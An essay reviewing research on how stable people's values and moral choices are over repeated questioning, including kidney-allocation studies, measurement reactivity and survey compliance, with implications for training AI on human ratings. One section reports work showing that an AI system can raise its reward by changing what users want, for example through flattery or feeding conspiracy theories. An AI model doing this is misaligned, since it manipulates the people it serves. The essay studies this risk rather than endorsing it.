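Psychologists study how stable values are by giving people the same questionnaire twice and correlating the scores. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) cites earlier correlations of about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, for people going through no particular upheaval. In its own studies of school pupils and university students, who answered again after three to twelve months, the correlations for individual values ranged from 0.48 to 0.76. Among 135 Australian adults who answered again after two years, they ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. The adults also answered a different questionnaire, which asked them to pick the most and least important values from a series of lists, so the longer gap may not be the only reason for their lower correlations.

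The adults who had been through more upheaval, such as the death of a spouse, changed their values more (a correlation of 0.25). Age was less strongly related to change. When one value rose, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle tended to rise with it and its opposites tended to fall. This pattern suggests more than random error, but a passing state could also produce it, since momentary ratings of values follow the circle too. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that because they measured values only twice, they may have caught temporary swings. They mention a study in which security became more important to people after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level.

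People might also give the same answers twice because they have a fixed picture of themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* describes a three-year study that also asked people who knew the participants to report on the participants' values. Their reports were no less stable than the participants' own, both in how participants compared with each other and in the order of each participant's values. People can have fixed pictures of those they know too, but the result makes it less likely that the stability comes only from how people like to see themselves.

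The longest records come from two German panels. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers who rated ten values every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017. Correlations between ratings in consecutive waves ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. In a representative panel of 7,833 people, surveyed at gaps of two to nine years, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. Average ratings changed slowly. The activists' rating of conservation, for example, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale over 18 years. Conservation also rose in the representative panel, but the two questions used to measure it were about having children and a happy partnership, so the rise may partly reflect people starting families.

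The intraclass correlations were 0.55 to 0.58 for the activists and 0.45 to 0.50 for the representative panel. About half of the variation therefore came from the same people answering differently in different years. Smallenbroek and colleagues take this as evidence that values keep developing throughout adulthood. But some of this year-to-year variation must be error or passing mood, and steady individual trends explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation in the activists' answers.

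In Converse's comparison of short and long gaps, most of the disagreement between the activists' earlier and later answers was evidently there after three and a half years, and the next fourteen added little. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the average correlation between all pairs of waves, however far apart, was only slightly lower than the average for neighbouring waves, about 0.6. If the answers had drifted steadily, each step would have multiplied the correlation by another 0.6, and the average over all pairs would have been about 0.36.

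Together with the drop from 0.90 to 0.60 over two years, this suggests that people have a core of lasting values and others that change within a year or two. The evidence for each comes from a different questionnaire, and the activists' questionnaire had only ten questions, so the core may be larger than it looks. A correlation of 0.90 over a month leaves little room for people's values to change within a week, yet their answers to particular moral questions change quite often in that time.

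### The same kidney decision, again and again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In cases where nearly everyone chose the same patient, participants repeated their answer about 99% of the time. In the second study's three controversial cases, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time.

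These departures don't seem to be the result of slips or haste. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual one, in one case averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1.

Much the same team then ran a larger study. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, published in November 2025, Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. The patients differed in eight ways:

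- how many children depended on them
- how many years of life they would gain
- how long they had waited
- how many hours a week they could work afterwards
- how much they drank before diagnosis
- how many serious crimes they had committed
- how obese they were
- how likely their body was to reject the kidney

The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, only a third of those who passed.

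Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. In the easiest pair, one patient would gain five more years of life but did worse on the other seven features. In a harder one, Patient A had no children, no convictions and no drinking habit but was obese, while Patient B had a normal weight, three children and two convictions, and drank one drink a day.

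The researchers measured how often people stuck to their usual answer, a quantity they call response stability. For person i and scenario S, it is:

RS(S; i) = times i chose their more frequent answer to S / times i saw S

If Marta saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times, the response stability for that pair would be 0.8. On average, people gave their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other.

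These percentages reflect more inconsistency than they seem to. With a stability of 0.8, two of Marta's answers picked at random would conflict 32% of the time. And because the "usual" answer is the one a person gave more often, even someone who flipped a coin at each of six showings would have an average stability of about 0.66. A departure rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

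All of this could happen without anyone's values changing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person whose scores for two patients are fixed two points apart will still choose the lower-scored one 12% of the time, which is about the rate Boerstler and colleagues saw in their controversial cases. Both studies also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found more departures when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. People would behave this way if their preferences were fixed but closely matched.

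Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent. If Marta thinks two patients have equal claims, she can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without contradicting herself. The choice would still matter to the patients, so a tool trained on her answers should be able to represent a tie instead of treating her latest choice as a settled preference.

### Whether the person's rule changed

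A person could also answer differently because she has started to weigh the features in a new way. To look for this, the researchers trained a separate statistical model on each person's choices in each session, then had the models for two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the extent to which their predictions agree, after allowing for chance:

MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

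If Marta's models for Monday and Thursday agree on 85% of pairs, and chance alone would give 50%, her model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Even someone who never changed her rule would score below 1, because 60 choices are too few to identify the rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with artificial participants who followed one fixed rule perfectly, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using other features only to break ties. In their second study, models trained on different sessions of the same artificial participant agreed on 88.6% of pairs. The figure was 79.6% for models of the same real person and 73.4% for models of two different people. Real people's agreement with themselves was therefore only about two-fifths of the way from the level for two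 different people to the level for perfect rule-followers.

In the larger study, model stability was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
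| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more complex rules, then simplified them in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and changed their weights a great deal |

"Unstable" here means only less stable than the median participant. The formula for the second split adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so the total includes four numbers for someone who completed five sessions but only two for someone who completed three. Unless the analysis corrected for this, some people may be in an unstable group because they left early.

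Instability made people harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of their choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on everyone's choices together narrowed the gap to 5 points, but only because that model did worse for all four groups, especially the stable ones.

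Part of the 0.16 follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since nobody can reliably predict a person who gives conflicting answers to the same question. The timing of the errors is more informative. If people's answers varied randomly around a fixed rule, a model trained on one session would make about as many errors on the last session as on the one right after its training session. In the least stable group, models made more errors on sessions further from the one they were trained on. This increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second.

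Error rates rose slowly. The researchers' regression for models trained on the first session implies an increase of about four percentage points in the least stable group and two in the most stable between the tenth later comparison and the 240th. Something besides random scatter seems to have caused the rise, but it could have been either a change of mind or growing boredom.

### Learning or fatigue

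Nearly half of the participants were in the two groups that came to rely on fewer features. The researchers offer two explanations. People may have worked out what mattered to them as they went along, in which case their later choices better reflect their values. Or they may have got tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, in which case their earlier choices do.

Suppose Marta takes part. In her first session she gives equal weight to four features, namely years gained, waiting time, children and criminal record. By the fifth, years gained has 85% of the weight and the other three have 5% each. The researchers measure the complexity of a rule by its entropy, which is higher when the weight is spread over more features:

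entropy = −Σ w × ln(w), where w is each feature's share of the weight

Marta's entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.59. One pair of patients appears in both the first and fifth sessions. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while Patient B would gain 15 and has two. Marta picks B in the first session and A in the fifth.

After 240 comparisons, she may have noticed that she kept favouring parents, decided that this was unfair to people without children, and settled on saving as many years of life as possible. Or it may be late in the evening after a day in the shop, and she compares "20" with "15" because that is the quickest comparison on the screen. In both cases she uses fewer features and probably answers faster, since practice and impatience both speed people up. Her answers would also become more consistent, because a rule with one main feature produces fewer close calls.

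If she went on choosing A, another hundred comparisons would not show whether she had been learning or was tired. If she was learning, a developer should train on the fifth session and give A the kidney, but if she was tired, the developer should train on the first session and give it to B.

High response stability can't settle the question either, since a tired person using a shortcut may pass the test for non-attitudes more easily than a careful person who weighs eight features afresh each time. In the study, people with more complex rules gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to decide, though the second link was modest. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters might lose some of the most thoughtful ones.

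Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. They had a little evidence about reasons, because people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from people's choices in the two groups with stable answers, who mentioned more features than they seemed to use. They may have been describing how they had meant to decide before they got tired, or they may have deliberately simplified their rule and described it badly. The difference between groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

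### Which answer to follow

Even if a developer knew exactly why Marta's answer had changed, someone would still have to decide which answer should count.

One reason to favor Marta's later answer is that she had more experience when she gave it. People also generally expect others to respect their current wishes, and it would be strange to hold her to an opinion she has given up. But a later answer is not necessarily wiser, since people sometimes agree to things because they are tired.

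One reason to trust her earlier answer is that she gave it while she was fresh, before the task or anyone else could wear her down. People sometimes ask others to hold them to an earlier wish for this reason. But if her earlier answer always overrode later ones, she could never outgrow it.

A reward model roughly averages all its ratings by default, but averaging can produce a decision that Marta would not have made at any time. Suppose she goes from caring only about children to caring only about years gained, and there are three patients. The first has two children and would gain 5 years. The second has none and would gain 20. The third has one child and would gain 17. The earlier Marta chooses the first patient and the later Marta chooses the second. If averaging makes two children count as much as 20 years, the third patient ranks first. That might be a sensible compromise between two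 people who disagree, but it is harder to justify as the view of one person who changed her mind. If her answers changed only because she was tired, the average partly reflects her fatigue.

The remaining option is to show Marta both answers and ask which she endorses. This fits the view that people's values show in their considered judgements, and it lets her reject a choice she made because she was tired. Similarly, Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from reflection, and to ignore changes due to fatigue or inattention.

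People may not be good judges of how they have changed. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 124 British students how important various values had been to them, were now and would be in the future. Students who rated both concern for others and self-enhancing values, such as wealth and power, reported that both were growing. When researchers follow people over time, however, these two kinds of value tend to move in opposite directions. Foad and colleagues asked about all three periods at once, so they could not check anyone's memory. Still, someone who reports becoming both more caring and more ambitious may be describing the person they hope to be.

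### When the system can change the person

So far the AI system has only tried to find out what Marta wants, but it might also affect what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. In one of its examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it could score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

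In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so a system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it makes him like them, and the system earns 100 points for each one after that. It breaks even after the second and is 100 points ahead after the third. The system gains by changing what Bob wants, even though each score accurately reflects what he wanted at the time.

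Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the system can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then changing the person is the best strategy for a system that plans far enough ahead. Suppose the system loses 50 points by making Marta fonder of flattery, then gains one extra point a day. A system planning a month ahead would leave her alone, but one planning a year ahead would change her.

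Shorter planning doesn't always help. A system that plans only for the next click will choose clickbait even if it makes people distrust the site. A system that plans further ahead would account for that distrust.

The options for handling Marta's kidney choices have the same problem. Scoring a system by the person's final preferences gives it the most freedom to change them, because her earlier preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A model can therefore gain by flattering or persuading them. Adding up people's preferences at each moment leads to Bob's case.

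Following the initial preferences also has problems, though it seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing in them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to become a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to dislike, and will keep encouraging him to continue.

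To choose the one set of preferences that seems right, such as those a person would endorse on reflection, someone has to decide which preferences those are. Asking the person may not be enough, because after they change, Alice endorses her new habits and Bob wants more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues also examine four ways of limiting a system's influence. The system could follow the preferences a person would have developed without it, or serve her current preferences only in ways that don't alter how they would naturally develop. Neither rule suits a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which is supposed to change people. The system could also ignore the future entirely, but that brings back the clickbait problem. Or it could act only when every version of the person, past or possible, would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. That rule protects Bob, but where his possible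 selves disagree strongly, it may not allow the system to do anything. They conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

They built their examples to show that each rule can fail, so the examples are little evidence of how often real systems behave this way. They also assume we can tell what a person would have wanted without the system, which is hard once she has used it daily for a year. But the problem remains even when the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, as they assume, so better measurement would not remove it.

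This matters for a developer who plans to ask people repeatedly. If Marta's chatbot has made her fonder of flattery, her newest ratings will favour it, and a model retrained on them will flatter her more. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining may not undo such a change, since the person may ask to stay as she is. Storing dated answers, instead of only the latest ones, would at least let someone compare what she wanted before and after she used the chatbot.

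A more recent response is to try to manage the change itself. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should ask how a person's preferences are changing and which kinds of influence are acceptable. They separate preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which change at different speeds. On this account, it is much less serious for a chatbot to get Marta to prefer shorter replies than to get her to care less about honesty.

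They want changes in values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information and protected from manipulation. These standards are reasonable, but they leave open the choice that the other rules also failed to settle. Someone still has to decide whether Alice's new ease about food is the result of manipulation or a healthy end to worrying, and the earlier and later Alice would disagree.

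Kanwal and Tran also count measurement as an influence on what people want. If they are right, filling in the form may have been changing Marta's answers all month, even without a chatbot's influence.

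## Whether repeated asking changes the answers

Suppose Marta's average rating for honesty is 3.4 in the first week, 3.1 in the second, and 2.9 in the third and fourth, though no chatbot has been flattering her and nothing else in her life has changed. Filling in the form could itself have lowered her ratings. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity, which means that measuring people changes what they do, feel or report. Stone distinguishes changes in the person from changes in how the person reports, and also describes ways a question or rating scale can take on a new meaning. Any of these could explain the decline in Marta's ratings.

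| What changed | How much honesty mattered to her | Why her average fell from 3.4 to 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | It fell from 3.4 to 2.9 | The prompts made her notice how much she worried about honesty, and she decided to worry less |
| Her reporting | It was 2.9 all month | She chose numbers that were too high at first, then settled down |
| The question's meaning | It was 3.4 all month, by her original standard | She came to expect more of a moment before she would rate it 4 |

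The shape of the line gives only weak clues about why the ratings changed. Exaggeration on the first few forms should fade quickly, while a change of mind might take weeks. But Marta could also change her mind in one evening, or adopt a stricter standard overnight. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence besides the ratings, such as step counts that show whether people who report more exercise are walking more. Stone points out that such objective measures are very uncommon for the things experience sampling usually covers. An objective measure of how important honesty is to someone is hard to imagine.

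### Why the first answer may be too high

For more than fifty years, researchers have noticed that people tend to report fewer and milder symptoms the second time they answer a survey. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues argue in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* that the first answers are too high, whereas many had assumed that the later ones were too low. They ran four experiments in which people started answering at different times, so that on a given day some were answering for the first time and others had answered before.

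The first experiment followed law graduates and their partners before and after the bar exam. The main group kept a diary twice a day for 44 days, starting five weeks before the exam. Other people gave their first report two weeks before the exam, the day before it, or a week after it. A week after the exam, the main group's anxiety had dropped sharply, but graduates answering for the first time that morning reported much more anxiety than the main group did (d = 0.84). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

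Only 23 graduates gave their first report after the exam, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain. But the main group showed a similar pattern. Its morning anxiety fell between the first and eighth days (d = 0.47), even though the exam was a week closer. Reported energy and hours of study showed no such drop.

In a second experiment, with 246 premedical students, first reports were higher for morning anxiety (0.56) but not for evening anxiety. This time they were also higher for hours of study (0.43). Higher first reports could badly distort estimates of change. Students' physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before their exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculate that the drop would have looked nearly three times as large if the earlier report had been the students' first.

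The effect was smaller (0.15 to 0.29) in a third experiment, which surveyed students every two months. Some of these students described their roommate's distress instead of their own, and their first reports were also slightly higher (0.13). Shrout and colleagues take this as evidence against a real change in feelings, since answering questions about a roommate shouldn't make the roommate feel better.

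These comparisons show that first answers differ from later ones. Concluding that the first answers are wrong also requires assuming that people on holiday a week after an exam should not be especially anxious. That assumption is plausible for anxiety, but no one could pick a date and say how much honesty ought to matter to Marta then.

In *Bias in Self-Reports* (2023), Anvari, Efendic and colleagues repeated the test online with 5,285 people in three experiments. In the first, one group answered on Tuesday and Wednesday and another only on Wednesday. On Wednesday, anxiety averaged 2.36 on a five-point scale among newcomers and 2.02 among people answering a second time (d = 0.33). The difference was 0.26 for negative feelings in general, 0.13 for positive ones and a negligible 0.04 for energy. In the third experiment, with two weeks between surveys, newcomers reported slightly more symptoms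 of anxiety, depression and physical illness (0.12 to 0.13).

The second experiment tested whether the first survey had calmed people. On Tuesday, one group answered questions about serenity but none about current anxiety, and on Wednesday both groups answered both. If taking part had made people calmer, the group surveyed on Tuesday should have been less anxious and more serene than the other group on Wednesday. Anvari and colleagues found neither, with differences of only 0.06 and 0.04. They conclude that a change in feelings can't be the whole explanation. The test doesn't rule out that answering questions about anxiety calms people in a way that answering questions about serenity doesn't.

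### Studies that found little or no elevation

Several other researchers found little evidence of the effect. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) combines seven experience sampling studies whose participants varied widely in age. The pooled differences between early and later reports ranged from −0.05 to 0.14. Negative mood was not reliably elevated in early reports, and a small elevation in positive mood disappeared after adjustment for the timing of reports. But these studies compared people's later answers with their own earlier ones, not with answers from randomly assigned newcomers. Anvari and colleagues point out that real changes over time could have hidden an elevation.

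In *Routinely randomise the display and order of items*, Arslan, Reitz and colleagues analysed 57,061 diary entries from 1,259 women, who took part for up to 70 days. Six questions, on subjects such as loneliness, stress and mood, each appeared on randomly chosen days, so some women first saw a question well after starting the diary. Seeing a question for the first time shifted their answers by between −0.06 and 0.07 points on a five-point scale, which is close to zero.

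Arslan and colleagues suggest that the elevation may come from starting a survey rather than from meeting a new question. The Anvari experiment with serenity suggests otherwise. Only one of its two groups was new to the survey, but both were new to the anxiety questions, and their anxiety ratings hardly differed. Shrout and colleagues' fourth experiment also supports familiarity with the questions as the explanation. Students who had spent a week on an apparently unrelated health diary showed no elevation when they began a diary about their exam. A developer who adds a question about fairness in the third week therefore can't be sure whether the first answers to it will be too high.

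The evidence closest to ratings of values also shows no clear effect of repeated asking. In *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample*, Anvari, Arslan and colleagues (2024) asked 3,329 people about their life satisfaction and traits such as assertiveness and sympathy. Half had answered the same questions two weeks earlier. The differences between the two groups ranged from −0.07 to 0.04, and the researchers could rule out any larger than 0.16 in either direction.

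That is encouraging, since a statement such as "I sympathize with the homeless" resembles a question about values more than a question about anxiety does. But the participants had completed a median of 368 studies on the same website, so if their answers were elevated at first, they may have stopped being so long before this study. They also rated the traits on a scale from disagreement to agreement, whereas the experiments that found elevation used scales that started at "not at all". Marta's form has the second kind of scale, from "not important at all" to "very important", and asks about moments instead of traits.

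An inflated first answer would hardly affect Marta's average. With the invented variances used earlier, single answers have a standard deviation of 1, so an elevation of 0.33 standard deviations would add 0.33 points to her first answer and less than 0.004 to her average over ninety forms. If the elevation lasted the whole first week, it would add about 0.08 to that average. A developer who asked her only once would get an answer inflated by the full 0.33 points. Initial elevation is therefore a reason to ask more than once, and Shrout and colleagues suggest dropping the first observations or letting people practise beforehand.

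The initial elevation matters more for comparisons over time, because it alone could produce a drop from the first day to the thirtieth. It could also change the order of Marta's priorities if it raised some values more than others. The experiments give some reason to worry about this, since the elevation was usually larger for negative states than for positive ones. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* reports that first-day answers can also differ from later ones in how widely they vary, although that analysis had no randomised groups.

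### When asking changes what people do or feel

Studies of exercise provide clearer evidence of change in the person, because a device can count steps. *The observer in the Pocket* (Allmeta, 2026) includes a 2022 review by König and colleagues of 31 studies on whether digital measurement changes health behaviour. About four-fifths of the studies concerned physical activity. The reviewers combined seven experiments on activity and found that measurement had a small effect (d between 0.27 and 0.30). The few studies of other behaviours gave mixed results.

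How much a measurement changes behaviour seems to depend on how much people engage with it. Allmeta describes a 2009 experiment by Clemes and Parker in which step counts rose significantly only when people had to write them in a diary, not when they merely wore the counter. One explanation is that recording a behaviour makes people compare it with what they would like to do, and then try to close the gap. Marta's form could work in the same way. After tapping 1 for helping three evenings in a row, she might phone her father. Her next rating would be accurate, but the form would have helped cause the call.

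Some behaviours change more easily than others. In Allmeta's own study, 82 people photographed and described everything they ate for eight days. Their fruit and vegetable consumption showed signs of reactivity, but their snacking did not. The signs were clearest among people who had used detailed tracking apps before and thought their fruit and vegetable consumption was easy to change. If the same is true of values, a form might prompt more small kindnesses without making anyone more willing to lose a customer by telling the truth. Helping would then rise relative to honesty in Marta's record because it is easier to act on, not because she cares about it more.

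For moods and thoughts, the evidence is less consistent. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 313 students in Germany to answer prompts three or nine times a day for a week. Average mood didn't change in either group. Over the week, students found it slightly easier to say how they felt, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but the increase was about the same in both groups.

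The experiment tested whether six extra sets of questions about mood and the situation made a difference. Both groups answered the questions about how clear their feelings were three times a day. No group went without prompts, so the result doesn't show that three prompts a day have no effect. Students who found the ratings easier may have understood their feelings better, or may simply have got used to the scale.

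In *A mixed-method investigation into measurement reactivity to the experience sampling method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023) gave 151 students 30 or 60 questions three, six or nine times a day for two weeks, then interviewed 50 of them. In the interviews, participants said they had become more aware of their emotions, but their momentary ratings of emotional awareness had fallen.

Both could be true. Someone who has spent two weeks examining her feelings may realise how often she doesn't know what she feels, and so rate her awareness lower. Or the novelty may have worn off, and students may have told the interviewer what seemed natural to say after two weeks of questions about emotions. Eisele and colleagues also found that positive mood declined and each person's ratings varied less as the study went on. Changes in behaviour were rare in both the ratings and the interviews, and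 the number of prompts had no consistent effect.

Another way to test for reactivity is to add the important questions partway through a study. In *Does Assessment Alter Responses?*, Macintyre, Heron and colleagues (2021) had 75 undergraduate women complete four surveys a day for 11 days, and added questions about comparing their bodies with other people's on the fifth day. After that, the women reported losing control of their eating less often and described the people they were with as less pleasant. Questionnaires completed before and after the study showed no significant change. Macintyre and colleagues see limited cause for concern about reactivity. Since everyone got the new questions on the same day, both differences could also come from something else that changed during the study, such as the women growing tired of reporting.

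An average can also stay flat when people change in opposite directions. Conner and Reid found in 2012 that happiness rose with frequent prompts among people low in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distressed, and with infrequent prompts among people high in it. In the German experiment, about half the students' moods improved over the week and the rest got worse, while the average stayed flat. Most of those differences may have had nothing to do with the prompts.

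### When the question comes to mean something else

Answering a questionnaire can also teach people about its subject. Knowles and colleagues examined this in 1996 with a questionnaire on anxiety. According to Stone's summary, people who answered repeatedly learned more about anxiety and began to set a higher standard for saying they had it. If nothing else changed, their reported anxiety would fall. The shift could begin within a single session, with people giving more extreme answers to the early questions than to the later ones.

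The meaning of "honest" can shift with repeated asking at least as much as that of "anxious". On her first form, Marta may take it to mean not lying to customers. She truthfully tells one that his repair will cost $200, and rates her honesty 4. After three weeks of answering the question, she has begun to think that honesty also means mentioning that a used part would halve the price. She has the same conversation with another customer, realises afterwards that she didn't mention the used part, and lowers her rating to 3 because she has started to take honesty more seriously.

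A developer who retrained a chatbot on her latest ratings would wrongly conclude from the lower number that she now wants less honesty from it. She would probably object more than before to a true reply that left out something important.

People can start using a rating scale differently even when the question stays the same. Stone describes scale recalibration, in which an extreme experience, such as the pain of childbirth, can redefine the top of a scale, so that people give a lower number to a pain they would once have rated higher. Suppose Marta discovers that her mistake ruined a customer's laptop, tells him, and pays for a new one. That evening she rates honesty 4. The next morning she has a conversation about a bill that would have been a 4 last week but now seems like a 3. She still understands "honest" the same way, but her example of "very important" is now more demanding.

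Recalibration should follow a particular event and might affect Marta's ratings of several values at once, whereas a new understanding of honesty should mostly affect her honesty rating. Subtracting her overall average from each rating would remove a change that lowered all of them equally, but not the effect of a stricter standard for honesty alone.

Researchers have tried to correct for this with a then-test, which asks people afterwards to rate the earlier period again by their present standard. Marta might change her first week's average from 3.4 to 2.9, which would suggest that her standard had changed rather than her values. But this brings back the memory errors that experience sampling is meant to avoid. Stone notes that the then-test has failed to reduce bias, and cites a randomised study in which including it changed people's other answers. Marta could instead rate the same written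 description of a conversation in the first and last weeks. This would depend less on memory, though she might recognise the description and repeat her earlier rating.

### Repeating an opinion, and seeing one's own values

Most of this evidence concerns moods, symptoms and habits, and repetition may affect attitudes differently. Downing, Judd and Brauer reported in 1992 that people who repeatedly expressed an attitude came to hold it more extremely, whether they started with a mild like or a mild dislike.

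If repeated asking pushes people's ratings apart, a group average might not show it at all. Suppose Marta's rating for honesty rises from 3.2 to 3.5 over a month while her brother's falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Their average stays at 2.5, but the gap between them grows from 1.4 to 2.0. The intraclass correlation would rise too, so the form would seem to measure their values more reliably. Marta's increase could also offset the drop that follows an initially elevated rating, so her ratings would stay flat and look stable.

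Brauer, Judd and Gliner extended the finding in 1995, reporting that repeating one's position contributes to attitudes becoming more extreme in group discussions. But these were laboratory studies of attitudes, not weeks of prompts about values in everyday life. The students in Eisele and colleagues' study gave less varied ratings over time, which doesn't look like growing extremity, although they were rating feelings and experiences, not values. So it is reasonable to worry that repeated questions about values have this effect, but not to assume it. The effect is more likely when people state the same position each time, such as "honesty is important to me", than when each form covers a different fifteen minutes.

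Choosing can also change how people judge the reasons for a choice. In a 1999 experiment by Holyoak and Simon, people who reached a verdict in an invented legal case came to evaluate the arguments in ways that supported their verdict. If Marta picks a frank chatbot reply over a kind one, arguments for frankness may seem stronger to her the next time. Her later choices would then be more consistent partly because of the first one, which might have been nearly random.

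The psychologist Milton Rokeach went further and used people's answers to change their values on purpose. In experiments that began in the 1960s, he had students rank 18 values, then showed them that other students at their university had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested this meant students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many who saw this moved equality up their lists, and the change lasted more than a year. They were also more likely to respond to an invitation to join that the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sent them months later.

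The students could probably tell which ranking Rokeach approved of, and some may have changed their answers to please him. But a wish to please him would not easily explain their response to a letter with no apparent connection to the study. In 1979 Rokeach and colleagues used the same approach in a half-hour television programme, and reported that it changed viewers' values and increased donations to related causes. Maio and colleagues used a version of it in a 2009 experiment and found that when one group of values became more important to people, compatible values did too and opposing ones became less important, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

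The basic finding, that confronting people with their own ranking of values can change it, has therefore held up reasonably well. But Rokeach also compared their rankings with other people's and interpreted them critically, so the finding doesn't show that filling in a form has the same effect on its own. It is a reason to be careful with feedback. A developer might send Marta a monthly chart of her values to keep her interested, perhaps with a note that she rates honesty higher than most users but helping lower. That would be close to Rokeach's procedure, and her ratings the next month would partly be a response to the chart.

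### When a changed answer might be a better one

Some people would welcome these effects. If Charles Taylor was right that putting a judgement into words helps form it, then a month of questions might help Marta work out what she values, and her last answers would deserve more trust than her first. Allmeta similarly argues that clinicians can treat reactivity as a free "digital nudge" instead of only as an error. A patient who eats more vegetables while recording her meals has at least shown that she is able to change her diet.

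Although the prompts would benefit Marta, they would also make her less like most of a chatbot's users, who have not spent a month thinking about honesty. Her answers might be a better guide to what she would want on reflection but a worse guide to what those users want now. Which matters more depends on whether a developer is building a chatbot for Marta or using her answers to represent other people.

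The claim that the questions helped her also needs evidence. One sign would be a new answer that lasts after the prompts stop. Suppose her rating for honesty rises from 3.0 to 3.5 during the month. If it is back at 3.0 three months later, she was probably responding to the constant reminders. If it is still 3.5, the reminders alone can't explain it. The follow-up should include several forms so that the result doesn't depend only on her first answer after a long break.

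For the questions to have helped Marta, she would have to endorse the change as well as keep it, because bad changes can last too. A month of prompts might leave her anxiously checking every sentence she says to a customer and wishing she had never started. A researcher could show her both sets of answers without saying which came first, then ask which she stands by and what she understood by "honest" each time. If she prefers the later answers and explains that she used to think honesty only meant not lying, then the questions did help her, even though part of the change was in how she understood the word.

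Rokeach's experiments meet the first condition better than most, with follow-ups more than a year later. Eisele and colleagues came closer to the second by interviewing people, but they did so at the end of the two weeks, too early to know whether the changes would last. Marta's endorsement isn't fully independent evidence, since the prompts that changed her ratings may also have changed what she is willing to stand by. Her endorsement would be stronger evidence if she could also say what the questions had led her to notice, such as the used part she hadn't mentioned.

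## Who keeps answering, and how carefully

The calculations so far assume that Marta answers all ninety prompts and reads the questions each time. Few people would manage that for a month. If the moments she skips differ from the moments she reports, or if she starts tapping without reading, a developer can misread her record even though her values haven't changed.

### How many prompts people answer

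Compliance is the share of prompts that participants answer. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) report in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* that Wrzus and Neubauer pooled 477 articles and found average compliance of 79%, with higher rates in studies that paid participants. Williams, Lewthwaite and colleagues found 82% compliance across 68 datasets from adults in *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors*.

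These averages may overstate compliance. Of the 168 eligible studies that Williams and colleagues found, 71 didn't report compliance, and researchers with poor compliance may be less likely to publish. Some studies also dropped participants who answered too few prompts, but this seems to matter less, since average compliance was about the same before and after they were dropped.

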